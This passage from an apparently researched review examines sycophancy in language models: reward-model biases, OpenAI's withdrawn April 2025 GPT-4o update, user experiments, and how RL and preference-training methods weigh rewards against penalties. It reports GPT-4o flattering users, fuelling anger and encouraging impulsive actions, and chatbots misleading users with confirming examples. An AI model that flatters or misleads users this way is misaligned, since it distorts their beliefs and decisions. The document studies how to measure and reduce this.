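The results for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, may mostly reflect instability. It had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions, but when the user suggested that same answer, it stopped doing so in 40% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B more clearly favoured the user's suggestion. It almost always kept the correct answer first when the user suggested it, but stopped doing so more than half the time when the user suggested a different one. A user's suggestion is some evidence, so a reward model might reasonably change its ranking if the original scores were close, but the audit did not measure how close they were.

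Fein and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias toward agreement by finding the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to agreement and deleting it. The same method had reduced biases related to an answer's length and to expressions of uncertainty. But it could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without side effects, such as reducing support for their correct ones. Removing weights from chatbots had a similar drawback.

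The audit also suggests that a preference for confident wording could explain part of the gap that Shapira and colleagues measured. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hesitant one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Shapira and colleagues had instructed the model not to admit in the agreeing answers that the user might be wrong, which may have made those answers sound more confident. They did not control for length or tone, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to style.

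Preference data that appears neutral can increase sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Sycophantic agreement could increase substantially when all the preferred answers came from a more sycophantic model and all the rejected answers came from a less sycophantic one. The signal was spread throughout the dataset, so developers might not find it by checking individual answers for flattery.

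### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second account, published on 2 May, gave more detail. Besides the new reward from users' ratings, the update included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI added that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

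An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main reward scores correction 1 point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 2 points above correction. With 80% of the weight on the main reward and 20% on the ratings, correction leads by 0.4 points. With a 60/40 split, agreement leads by 0.2. If β is 2 and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, the first mixture would reduce agreement to 16% and the second would raise it to 39%. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the learner treats rewards and penalties alike in both.

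Human approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. If users like agreement, a sycophantic model will tend to pass a trial that measures what they like.

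The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and it later withdrew the update. Besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials went well.

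These accounts fit the theory of amplification but don't test it. OpenAI did not publish measurements of the reward gap or report what happened when it removed only the user ratings.

### Why users approve of agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophantic advice in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that endorsed or criticized what they had done.

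Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the comparisons of AI advisers, they also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the sycophantic adviser and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Yet in the live conversations, talking to the sycophantic chatbot made participants 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

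Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value advice that supports their view of themselves as good, and tend to trust a judge who rules in their favour. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so some may have believed they were rewarding accuracy. A warm, human-like style made little difference. Participants rated the same reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

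The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether people like being told they are right or dislike being told they are wrong. The distinction matters for understanding users but doesn't affect the amplification formula, because the two rewards enter it only as the difference between them.

Users may also approve of agreement because the chatbot has misled them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot can mislead even a user who updates by Bayes' rule and has no wish to be proved right. This happens when the chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's current belief and the user assumes that it chose them at random.

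Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. They think "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. If 10 sets of numbers fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second, a random example is 100 times as likely to be 8, 10, 12 under the first rule. A user who is shown 8, 10, 12 and assumes it was chosen at random would become 99% sure of the first rule. But a chatbot that chose 8, 10, 12 to match the user's guess would have given it under either rule, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the user should still be 50% sure.

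Batista and Griffiths tried a similar task with 557 people, using a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw one set of numbers, then stated a rule and their confidence in it. They did this again after each of two more sets from the chatbot, which gave different groups different kinds of examples.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
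|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had no instruction to agree, but its effects were close to those of the chatbot designed to confirm people's guesses. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than flattery did. However, the share of people who found the rule did not differ by a statistically significant amount between those given confirming examples and those given contradicting ones, and more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others. The experiment also doesn't explain why the default chatbot gave the examples it did. It may have been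 responding as if asked to check the guess.

Users in this position may send misleading feedback in good faith. Someone who has become 99% sure of a false rule will probably upvote answers that confirm it and downvote answers that reject it. If developers train on these ratings, the next version of the model will agree more often and may mislead more users, who will then approve of agreement even more. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training and measures of user engagement both reinforce sycophancy. Neither experiment tested the whole loop, which would require training a model on the participants' ratings and giving it to new participants.

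### Raters who wrote the prompt

The person who rates an answer in ChatGPT is usually the person who asked the question, but a developer can also hire raters to judge answers to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, though they have not tested this.

A rater may favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because the rater has the same misconception as the user and thinks the agreeing answer is correct. Raters who wrote the prompt themselves are especially likely to share its misconceptions. Independent raters will share them less often, so their choices should produce a smaller reward gap.

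Using independent raters doesn't fully solve the problem. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, raters who had not written the prompts still sometimes chose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They could not look anything up, so some may have shared the misconception and others may have found the false explanation convincing.

In a direct test, the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater would compare the same pair of answers. One reward model would then be trained on the prompt writers' choices and another on the independent raters'. If the conjecture is right, the first model should favour agreement with false claims by a larger margin. Asking the independent raters beforehand whether they believed each claim would help separate the two explanations. If those who knew a claim was false still preferred the answer that endorsed it, ignorance could not be the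 reason, and better-informed raters would not be enough to remove the bias.

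## How training weighs rewarded and penalised answers

Independent raters could shrink the reward gap, but they would not correct an algorithm that learned more from approval than from disapproval. The simplest training algorithm gives the two equal weight, but some methods that developers have built on it do not, by design or as a side effect.

### A single training step

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model computes a score, *z*, for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

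*p*(A) = e^*z*(A) / (e^*z*(A) + e^*z*(B) + e^*z*(C)).

In the basic policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, the model picks an answer and receives a reward, *r*. The algorithm then changes the scores in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, multiplied by *r*. Differentiating log *p*(A) gives 1 − *p*(A) for A's own score and −*p*(B) and −*p*(C) for the other two, so with a step size of η,

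change in the chosen answer's score = η × *r* × (1 − its probability),

change in any other answer's score = −η × *r* × (that answer's probability).

If the model picks A and the reward is +1, the scores change in proportion to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. If the reward is −1, they change by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

With a step size of 1, the penalty lowers A's probability from 60% to 44%. Of the 16 points A loses, 14 go to B and only 2 to C, because the other answers' scores rise in proportion to their existing probabilities. If C is correct, the penalty has mostly moved probability from one wrong answer to another. More penalties would eventually lower B's probability too, but a penalty does not indicate which of the remaining answers is right.

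A reward does carry that information, but only if the model produces the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model writes eight answers to each question, all eight will be wrong 99% of the time. Similarly, if a model almost never corrects users, raters will have almost no corrections to reward.

The step also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If A had a probability of 99%, a penalty would lower its score by only 0.01. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, count this as an advantage because it protects ordinary grammar that happens to appear in a wrong answer, but it also protects confident mistakes.

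### Rewards and penalties on average

Suppose C is correct. A developer could reward C and ignore A and B, or penalise A and B and ignore C. The table lists the resulting changes to the scores of A, B and C, in that order.

| Answer picked | How often | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0, 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 |
| B | 30% | 0, 0, 0 | +0.6, −0.7, +0.1 |
| C | 10% | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
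| Average | | −0.06, −0.03, +0.09 | −0.06, −0.03, +0.09 |

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are simply right or wrong, rewarding the right ones and penalising the wrong ones move the model in the same direction on average.

The same arithmetic applies to ratings. Suppose a model either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and the algorithm multiplies approvals by a weight *w*₊ and disapprovals by *w*₋. On average, the log-odds of agreement then change in proportion to

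(*w*₊ + *w*₋) × (share of agreeing replies approved − share of corrections approved).

The weights given to rewarded and penalised answers affect only how fast the model changes. If raters approve 70% of replies that agree with the user and 30% of replies that correct the user, the model comes to agree more often, whatever the weights are. If the percentages are reversed, it comes to agree less often. In this simple case, therefore, learning more from approval than from disapproval cannot make a model sycophantic if the ratings are accurate, and heavier penalties would not cure sycophancy caused by biased ratings.

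This result holds only with many answers, all written by the current version of the model. Developers usually collect only a few answers per question and often take several training steps on the same batch, which causes most of the asymmetries that matter in practice.

### Baselines and clipping

Most current methods subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training on mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is

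(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The numerator is a prediction error: the answer's reward minus the group's average, which serves as the expected outcome. Suppose six of eight answers are right and earn 1, while two are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.75, so each right answer gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75 before the division. Each wrong answer counts three times as much as each right one, but the two groups have equal total weight, at 1.5 each. Comparing individual answers would therefore suggest a strong bias towards bad news, even though the method is balanced overall.

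When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For example, if all eight replies to a prompt agree with a mistaken user and earn the same low score, training does not penalise the sycophancy. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies weightings that avoid this. One gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1, even if the group contains no right answer.

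Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, GRPO and the older method PPO maximize

min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where *A* is the advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. If ε is 0.2, a rewarded token gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalized token gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. Equal percentages are not quite equal steps, since a token that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% below where it started. A rare token also gains little in absolute terms, as a 20% rise takes it only from 1% to 1.2%.

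Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that the first step on each batch is never clipped, because the new and old probabilities are still the same, so a large first step can carry the model well past the clipping limit. Some developers raise only the upper limit, a heuristic called clip-high, which gives rewarded tokens more room to rise without giving penalized tokens more room to fall.

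### Training on preferences and labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most familiar form of preference tuning. For each pair of answers, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The formula treats the two answers even-handedly, but it depends only on the gap between them. The loss falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, and it also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one drops further.

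In the three-answer example, with a separate score for each answer, DPO would always raise the preferred answer. In a real model, different answers depend on the same weights, so lowering one can also lower a similar one. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, corrects them politely 30% of the time and corrects them bluntly 10% of the time. Raters prefer the polite correction to the blunt one. If training lowers the blunt correction's score by 2 and the polite one's by 1, the loss falls because the gap between them has widened. But polite corrections fall to 15% and blunt ones to 2%, while agreement rises to 83%, even though the raters never saw an agreeing reply. These numbers are invented, and it is unclear how often anything like this makes real models more sycophantic.

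Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) comes closest to building valence asymmetry into training. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. KTO needs no pairs, only answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and it assigns each answer a value:

- λ_D × σ(β × (*R* − *z*₀)) if the answer is desirable,
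- λ_U × σ(β × (*z*₀ − *R*)) if it is undesirable.

Here *R* is log(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and *z*₀ is a reference point. Training raises the average value. The two λs weight desirable and undesirable answers separately, so at the reference point, doubling λ_U doubles the push from each undesirable answer.

Developers often choose unequal weights to balance unequal data. *SLIME* (2026) notes that these weights let KTO handle datasets with far fewer desirable examples than undesirable ones, or the reverse. If a dataset had ten times as many desirable examples as undesirable ones, a λ_U ten times as large as λ_D would make the two groups count about equally, while equal weights would let the desirable examples dominate. The λs alone therefore don't show whether training favours desirable or undesirable examples.

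The S-shaped function σ also flattens out at both ends, so KTO does little about a bad answer that has already become much more likely than it was at the start. When β × (*z*₀ − *R*) is −4, for example, the push against an undesirable answer is only about a fourteenth of its size at the reference point. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method did as well as or better than training on pairs, and suggests that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases.

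### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Zhu and colleagues tested what rewards and penalties each contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 7,500 problems with eight answers per problem, scoring right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers then measured how often the models solved new problems in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

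| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their usual weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

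A model trained only on penalties for wrong answers did almost as well on MATH as models trained on both rewards and penalties. The penalties shifted probability from wrong answers to others that already had a high probability, and in this model those were often right. Training only on rewards also improved accuracy on the first attempt, but it concentrated probability on a few solutions, so over many attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. The differences on AIME are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is just two problems.

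A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, but the researchers trained and tested it with that mode off. Training with penalties alone brought its score on MATH to 94.0% with one attempt per problem, close to the 94.5% it scored with the mode on. Training with rewards alone did not improve its score. The model already had the ability, and rewards reinforced the weaker way of answering it started with. Penalties might help much less if a model's next most likely answer is usually wrong too.

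Two kinds of training that push the same way on average should not produce such different models. Decugis and colleagues' explanation involves Adam, the standard algorithm for turning these pushes into changes to the model's parameters. A penalty slightly raises the probability of every token the model did not produce, and a reward slightly lowers it. These side effects cancel when rewards and penalties balance. Otherwise, Adam magnifies them, because it rescales tiny pushes to about the size of large ones. Extra weight on successes then narrows the model's range of answers, and extra weight on failures widens it.

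They tested this by dividing all penalties by a number, δ, and leaving rewards alone. Large values of δ made a 7-billion-parameter model's output increasingly uniform, and very small values made it lose what it had learned in fine-tuning. When they chose a fixed balance for each model, they used a δ of 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model but 0.3 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one, which makes penalties two to three times as strong. They advise starting with equal weights and strengthening penalties only if the answers become too uniform. The method they finally recommend makes this adjustment automatically during training. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that right answers sharpen existing patterns and wrong ones encourage exploration, and concluded that training needs both.

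Unequal weights can also be justified when one kind of feedback is more reliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined automatic answer checkers. When a language model checked its own work, nearly all the answers it marked wrong were wrong, but so were a substantial share of those it marked right. Such approvals are weak evidence, as users' praise can be, so ignoring them is not an update bias.

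### Learning from an older model's answers

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that training should emphasize successes, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But they studied off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers produced by an earlier version of itself. The model may have little to learn from the earlier version's failures, because it might never have made those mistakes itself.

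Arnal and colleagues' method multiplies the log-probability of each answer by *r* − *V*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *V* is an adjustable baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model learns only from successes when *V* is 0, which is the same as fine-tuning on approved answers, and only from failures when *V* is 1. *V* makes no difference on average when the current model wrote the answers, but it determines how the trained model behaves when an older version wrote them. For a simple model with a separate score for each answer, Arnal and colleagues proved that a baseline below the older model's average reward leads to an improved model that still gives a variety of answers. Once the baseline reaches that average, the model generally ends up giving only one answer, which may not be the best.

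The researchers simulated a choice among 100 options, where the older model's average reward was 0.54, and the predicted collapse occurred as the baseline crossed that value. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, using answers written by an older model that was replaced only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed. Training was more stable with the baseline 0.1 lower, and the researchers recommend this small change. Where half the answers are right and rewards are +1 and −1, it turns advantages of +1 and −1 into +1.1 and −0.9.

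Two later works argue that this change isn't really about successes and failures. Lowering the baseline by an amount *d* gives

(*r* − average + *d*) × log *p* = (*r* − average) × log *p* + *d* × log *p*.

The extra term raises the probability of every answer in the batch, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes it as imitation of the older model, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way. On this view, the lower baseline helps because it stops the model from drifting too far from the answers it learns from.

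The benefit also varies by task. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the method with GRPO on seven mathematics tests and found that it scored slightly higher on average, 48.4 against 46.4. It scored 9 points higher on MATH500, but 4.3 points lower on AIME 2025 and 4.5 points lower on AMC23.

Fine-tuning only on approved replies could make a model more sycophantic if those replies came from an older, more sycophantic version. In an earlier example, raters favoured accuracy, but the model agreed with mistaken users so often that 79% of its approved replies were still agreements. Suppose further training has reduced agreement to 50%, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on only the approved replies from that old batch. This would pull agreement back up towards 79%, whereas giving disapprovals the same weight would push it below 50%.

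The problem may be common, because the model that generates the answers rarely matches the model being trained exactly. Ritter and colleagues explain that developers often generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even when the weights are identical. In large systems, the program that generates the answers may also be using weights that are several updates old.

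### The missing test on sycophancy

Zhu, Arnal, Decugis and their colleagues all measured performance on tasks with checkable answers. No published study appears to have tested whether changing the relative weight of rewarded and penalised answers, while keeping the feedback the same, affects sycophancy.

The closest evidence comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which compared several ways of training OLMo 3 7B on the same preference data. The test challenged each version on 1,000 questions that all versions had answered correctly, using objections that did not suggest another answer. The starting model gave up 12.5% of its correct answers, and the model fine-tuned on only the preferred answers gave up 21.3%. The share was higher for methods that also trained the model away from the rejected answers, at 31.6% after DPO and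 33.6% after KTO.

Learning from negative signals thus went with more sycophancy, probably because of where the rejected answers came from. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a tiny one the rejected answer. In the same test, the tiny model gave up 0.6% of its answers and the large one 13.6%, so training against the tiny model's answers may have made the trained model less likely to keep its own. When the researchers trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave up more than a third of its correct answers. Swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6% but also made OLMo much worse at answering questions. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the difference came from the feedback.

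This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Fine-tuning used a different loss and a learning rate five times as high, and the methods may have changed the model by different amounts. A method can look less sycophantic simply because the model learned less from it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), lowering DPO's learning rate reduced sycophancy but also reduced how much the model learned from the preference data.

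*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) varied the weights on different parts of the reward, such as correctness, and measured sycophancy. These weights change what the model is rewarded for, not how strongly it responds to rewards and penalties.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that negative feedback is inherently safer because telling a model what not to do avoids a problem with asking raters which answer is better. Such comparisons, it argues, mix up agreement with the user and quality, and more data of the same kind can't separate the two. But users who dislike being corrected can penalise corrections as easily as they can reward agreement, and when the answers are newly generated, penalties alone push the model in the same direction as rewards alone. Any advantage would have to come from asking raters a different question, such as whether an answer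 endorses a falsehood, rather than from giving more weight to their disapproval.

A direct experiment would start with one model and one set of rules for rating its replies to users who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Researchers would multiply approvals by *w*₊ and disapprovals by *w*₋, and train versions with *w*₊ to *w*₋ ratios of 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. They should keep the sum of the weights constant, because it sets the speed of learning, and compare the versions after equal improvement in their ratings. At each ratio, they would need to train one version on fresh answers and another on answers from an older, more sycophantic model. They would need to run the experiment twice, once with ratings that favour accuracy and once with ratings that favour agreement. The tests should include both correct and mistaken objections, so that a model that is merely stubborn isn't mistaken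 for a success.

If the simple arithmetic holds for real models, then with fresh answers the ratings should determine whether sycophancy rises or falls, and the ratio of the weights should matter little. With old answers, the versions that learned mostly from approval should keep more of the older model's sycophancy. If giving approvals more weight still made a model more sycophantic with fresh answers and accurate ratings, unequal learning would itself be a cause of sycophancy. This could happen through the narrowing that Zhu and colleagues observed, if a model that usually agrees at the start stopped producing corrections before raters had rewarded enough of them.

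## Reducing sycophancy without making models stubborn

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the usual test of sycophancy, because it would never drop a correct answer under pushback, but it would also keep every mistake users pointed out. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring two rates. Unsupported yielding is how often a model abandons correct answers when a user objects without evidence, and warranted updating is how often it corrects wrong answers when someone supplies good evidence.

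### Two models with the same sycophancy score

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Users then object to every right answer without giving evidence, and offer good evidence against every wrong one. Both models abandon 10% of their right answers, so they have the same sycophancy score and each loses 7. Model A accepts 60% of the good corrections and gains 18 right answers, while Model B accepts 10% and gains 3. Model A finishes with 81 right answers and Model B with 66, which is fewer than the 70 it would have had if it never changed an answer.

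Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the share of questions a model first gets right, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

Follow-ups raise accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 86% for Model A and 50% for Model B. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so follow-ups help only if it is more selective about which answers it changes.

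The formula assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If they challenged 20% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, Model A would gain 5.4 right answers and lose 1.4, while Model B would gain 0.9 and lose 1.4.

Even this pair of rates can mislead if a test contains only good evidence. A model that believed any passage resembling a reference would score perfectly on warranted updating, but it would believe a false passage just as readily. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, while rebuttals with citations produced the most from right to wrong. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether seven assistants accepted correct suggestions and rejected incorrect ones, and found that willingness to update did not by itself make a model selective.

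### Measuring both rates

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four small open models. They used questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about little-known people and places (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math word problems (AQuA).

Each model first answered the questions without feedback. To measure yielding, the researchers returned to the questions it had answered correctly, and had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?" To measure updating, they returned to the questions it had answered wrongly and supplied a passage supporting the correct answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. One version presented the passage as a reference note, and the other began it with "I think" to present it as the user's own claim. The table gives the average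 rates before any training.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Gemma abandoned 96% of its right answers on EX-FEVER but 20% on AQuA. Some of the switching on EX-FEVER may be reasonable. The models got only 60 to 66% of these true-or-false questions right, so they must have guessed many of them, and a fairly reliable user's disagreement could justify changing an answer.

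On TruthfulQA, models given the reference notes corrected only 7 to 17% of wrong answers, perhaps because the notes often left some reasoning to the model. For example, one question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, but the model has to work out that Monaco is too small.

### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model on two sets of examples, separately and together. The first set taught the model to keep a correct answer under pressure, and the second taught it to adopt the correct answer after seeing evidence. The table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, on questions it had not seen in training.

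| Training | Questions | Yielding | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Pressure only | PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Pressure only | EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Pressure only | AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Both | TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Both | PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
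| Both | EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Both | AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, pressure training would have looked like a success if only sycophancy had been tested, but the model lost about half of its chances to correct a mistake. The same training improved both behaviours on PopQA, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Across the four models, pressure training lowered yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and in nine of those 12 it also lowered at least one updating rate. Training on evidence alone could improve correction but increase yielding. On AQuA, it raised the share of mistakes that Llama 3.1 corrected after a reference note by 15.0 percentage points, but also raised the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure by 11.7 points.

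Training on both kinds of example improved all three measures in nine of the 16 combinations and gave mixed results in the other seven. Ma and colleagues stress the mixed results, but they called a result mixed if any measure worsened, even slightly. Gemma's only mixed result included a fall of half a point in updating on EX-FEVER, or about two questions.

Qwen3 was the clearest failure. Pressure training made it yield more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, and training on both kinds of example lowered its yielding on only one set, by 0.3 points. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3 already yielding little and updating at a high rate before training. It did yield little, but its average updating rates were the lowest of the four models. The training method may also have contributed. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on just the preferred answers from the pressure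 examples, its yielding fell on three of the four sets, though by only 0.3 points on one of them.

### Shared components

Ma and colleagues looked inside the models for why yielding and updating are hard to separate. They scored each internal component by multiplying how much its activity changed when the follow-up message arrived by how strongly that activity affected the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the 50 highest-scoring neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating had between 32 and 45 in common, depending on the model, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

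They also averaged the change in activity that each kind of message caused, which gave one direction for yielding and one for updating. Across models and question sets, the cosine similarity between these two directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

These measurements compared conversations with and without a follow-up message, so components that respond to any follow-up, or that help write any final answer, would appear on both lists. High cosine similarities can also arise without a shared mechanism. Lee measured a similarity of 0.785 between two comparable directions, then withdrew the result because randomly shuffling the labels gave values from 0.6 to 0.9. The weight-removal experiment described earlier is stronger evidence, because the weights that Shapira and colleagues selected for sycophancy also supported good corrections.

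Lee's replacement test suggests that the overlap depends on how much a model can write before it answers. Lee trained a classifier on three models' internal activity to predict which of their wrong answers they would correct after a challenge, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. The classifier improved on predictions from the models' confidence alone when Lee cut their replies short, but not when they had up to 1,024 tokens. Lee recorded the activity before the replies began, so the difference must come from what the models wrote.

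Ma and colleagues tried to separate yielding from updating by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity while it answers. They subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other. They called a setting selective if both updating rates rose and yielding did not. This separation increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama 3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the updating rates rose by 4.5 and 1.5. The test had only 120 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is about one question, and some of the ten settings may have qualified by chance.

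### Remedies that make models harder to move

Some remedies reduce how often a model accepts correct feedback as well as wrong feedback, because they give less weight to every message. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that the usual rates mix how far a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, so training can also lower both rates by making a model more confident in its answers.

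Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told each of 23 open models that a group of other models unanimously disagreed with its answer. They measured resistance, how often a model kept a right answer when the group was wrong, and receptivity, how often it accepted the group's right answer after making a mistake. Five remedies that asked for an immediate answer each raised one rate and lowered the other. Asking models to reflect, for example, raised resistance by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions and lowered receptivity by 15.3. On a graph of the two rates, the results for these five remedies and for models without any remedy lay close to a straight line.

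Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model answering immediately can rely only on its own answer and the group's. An instruction can make it favour one over the other, but doesn't give it a new way to tell which is right. The pressure they studied came from other models, so remedies might perform differently with users.

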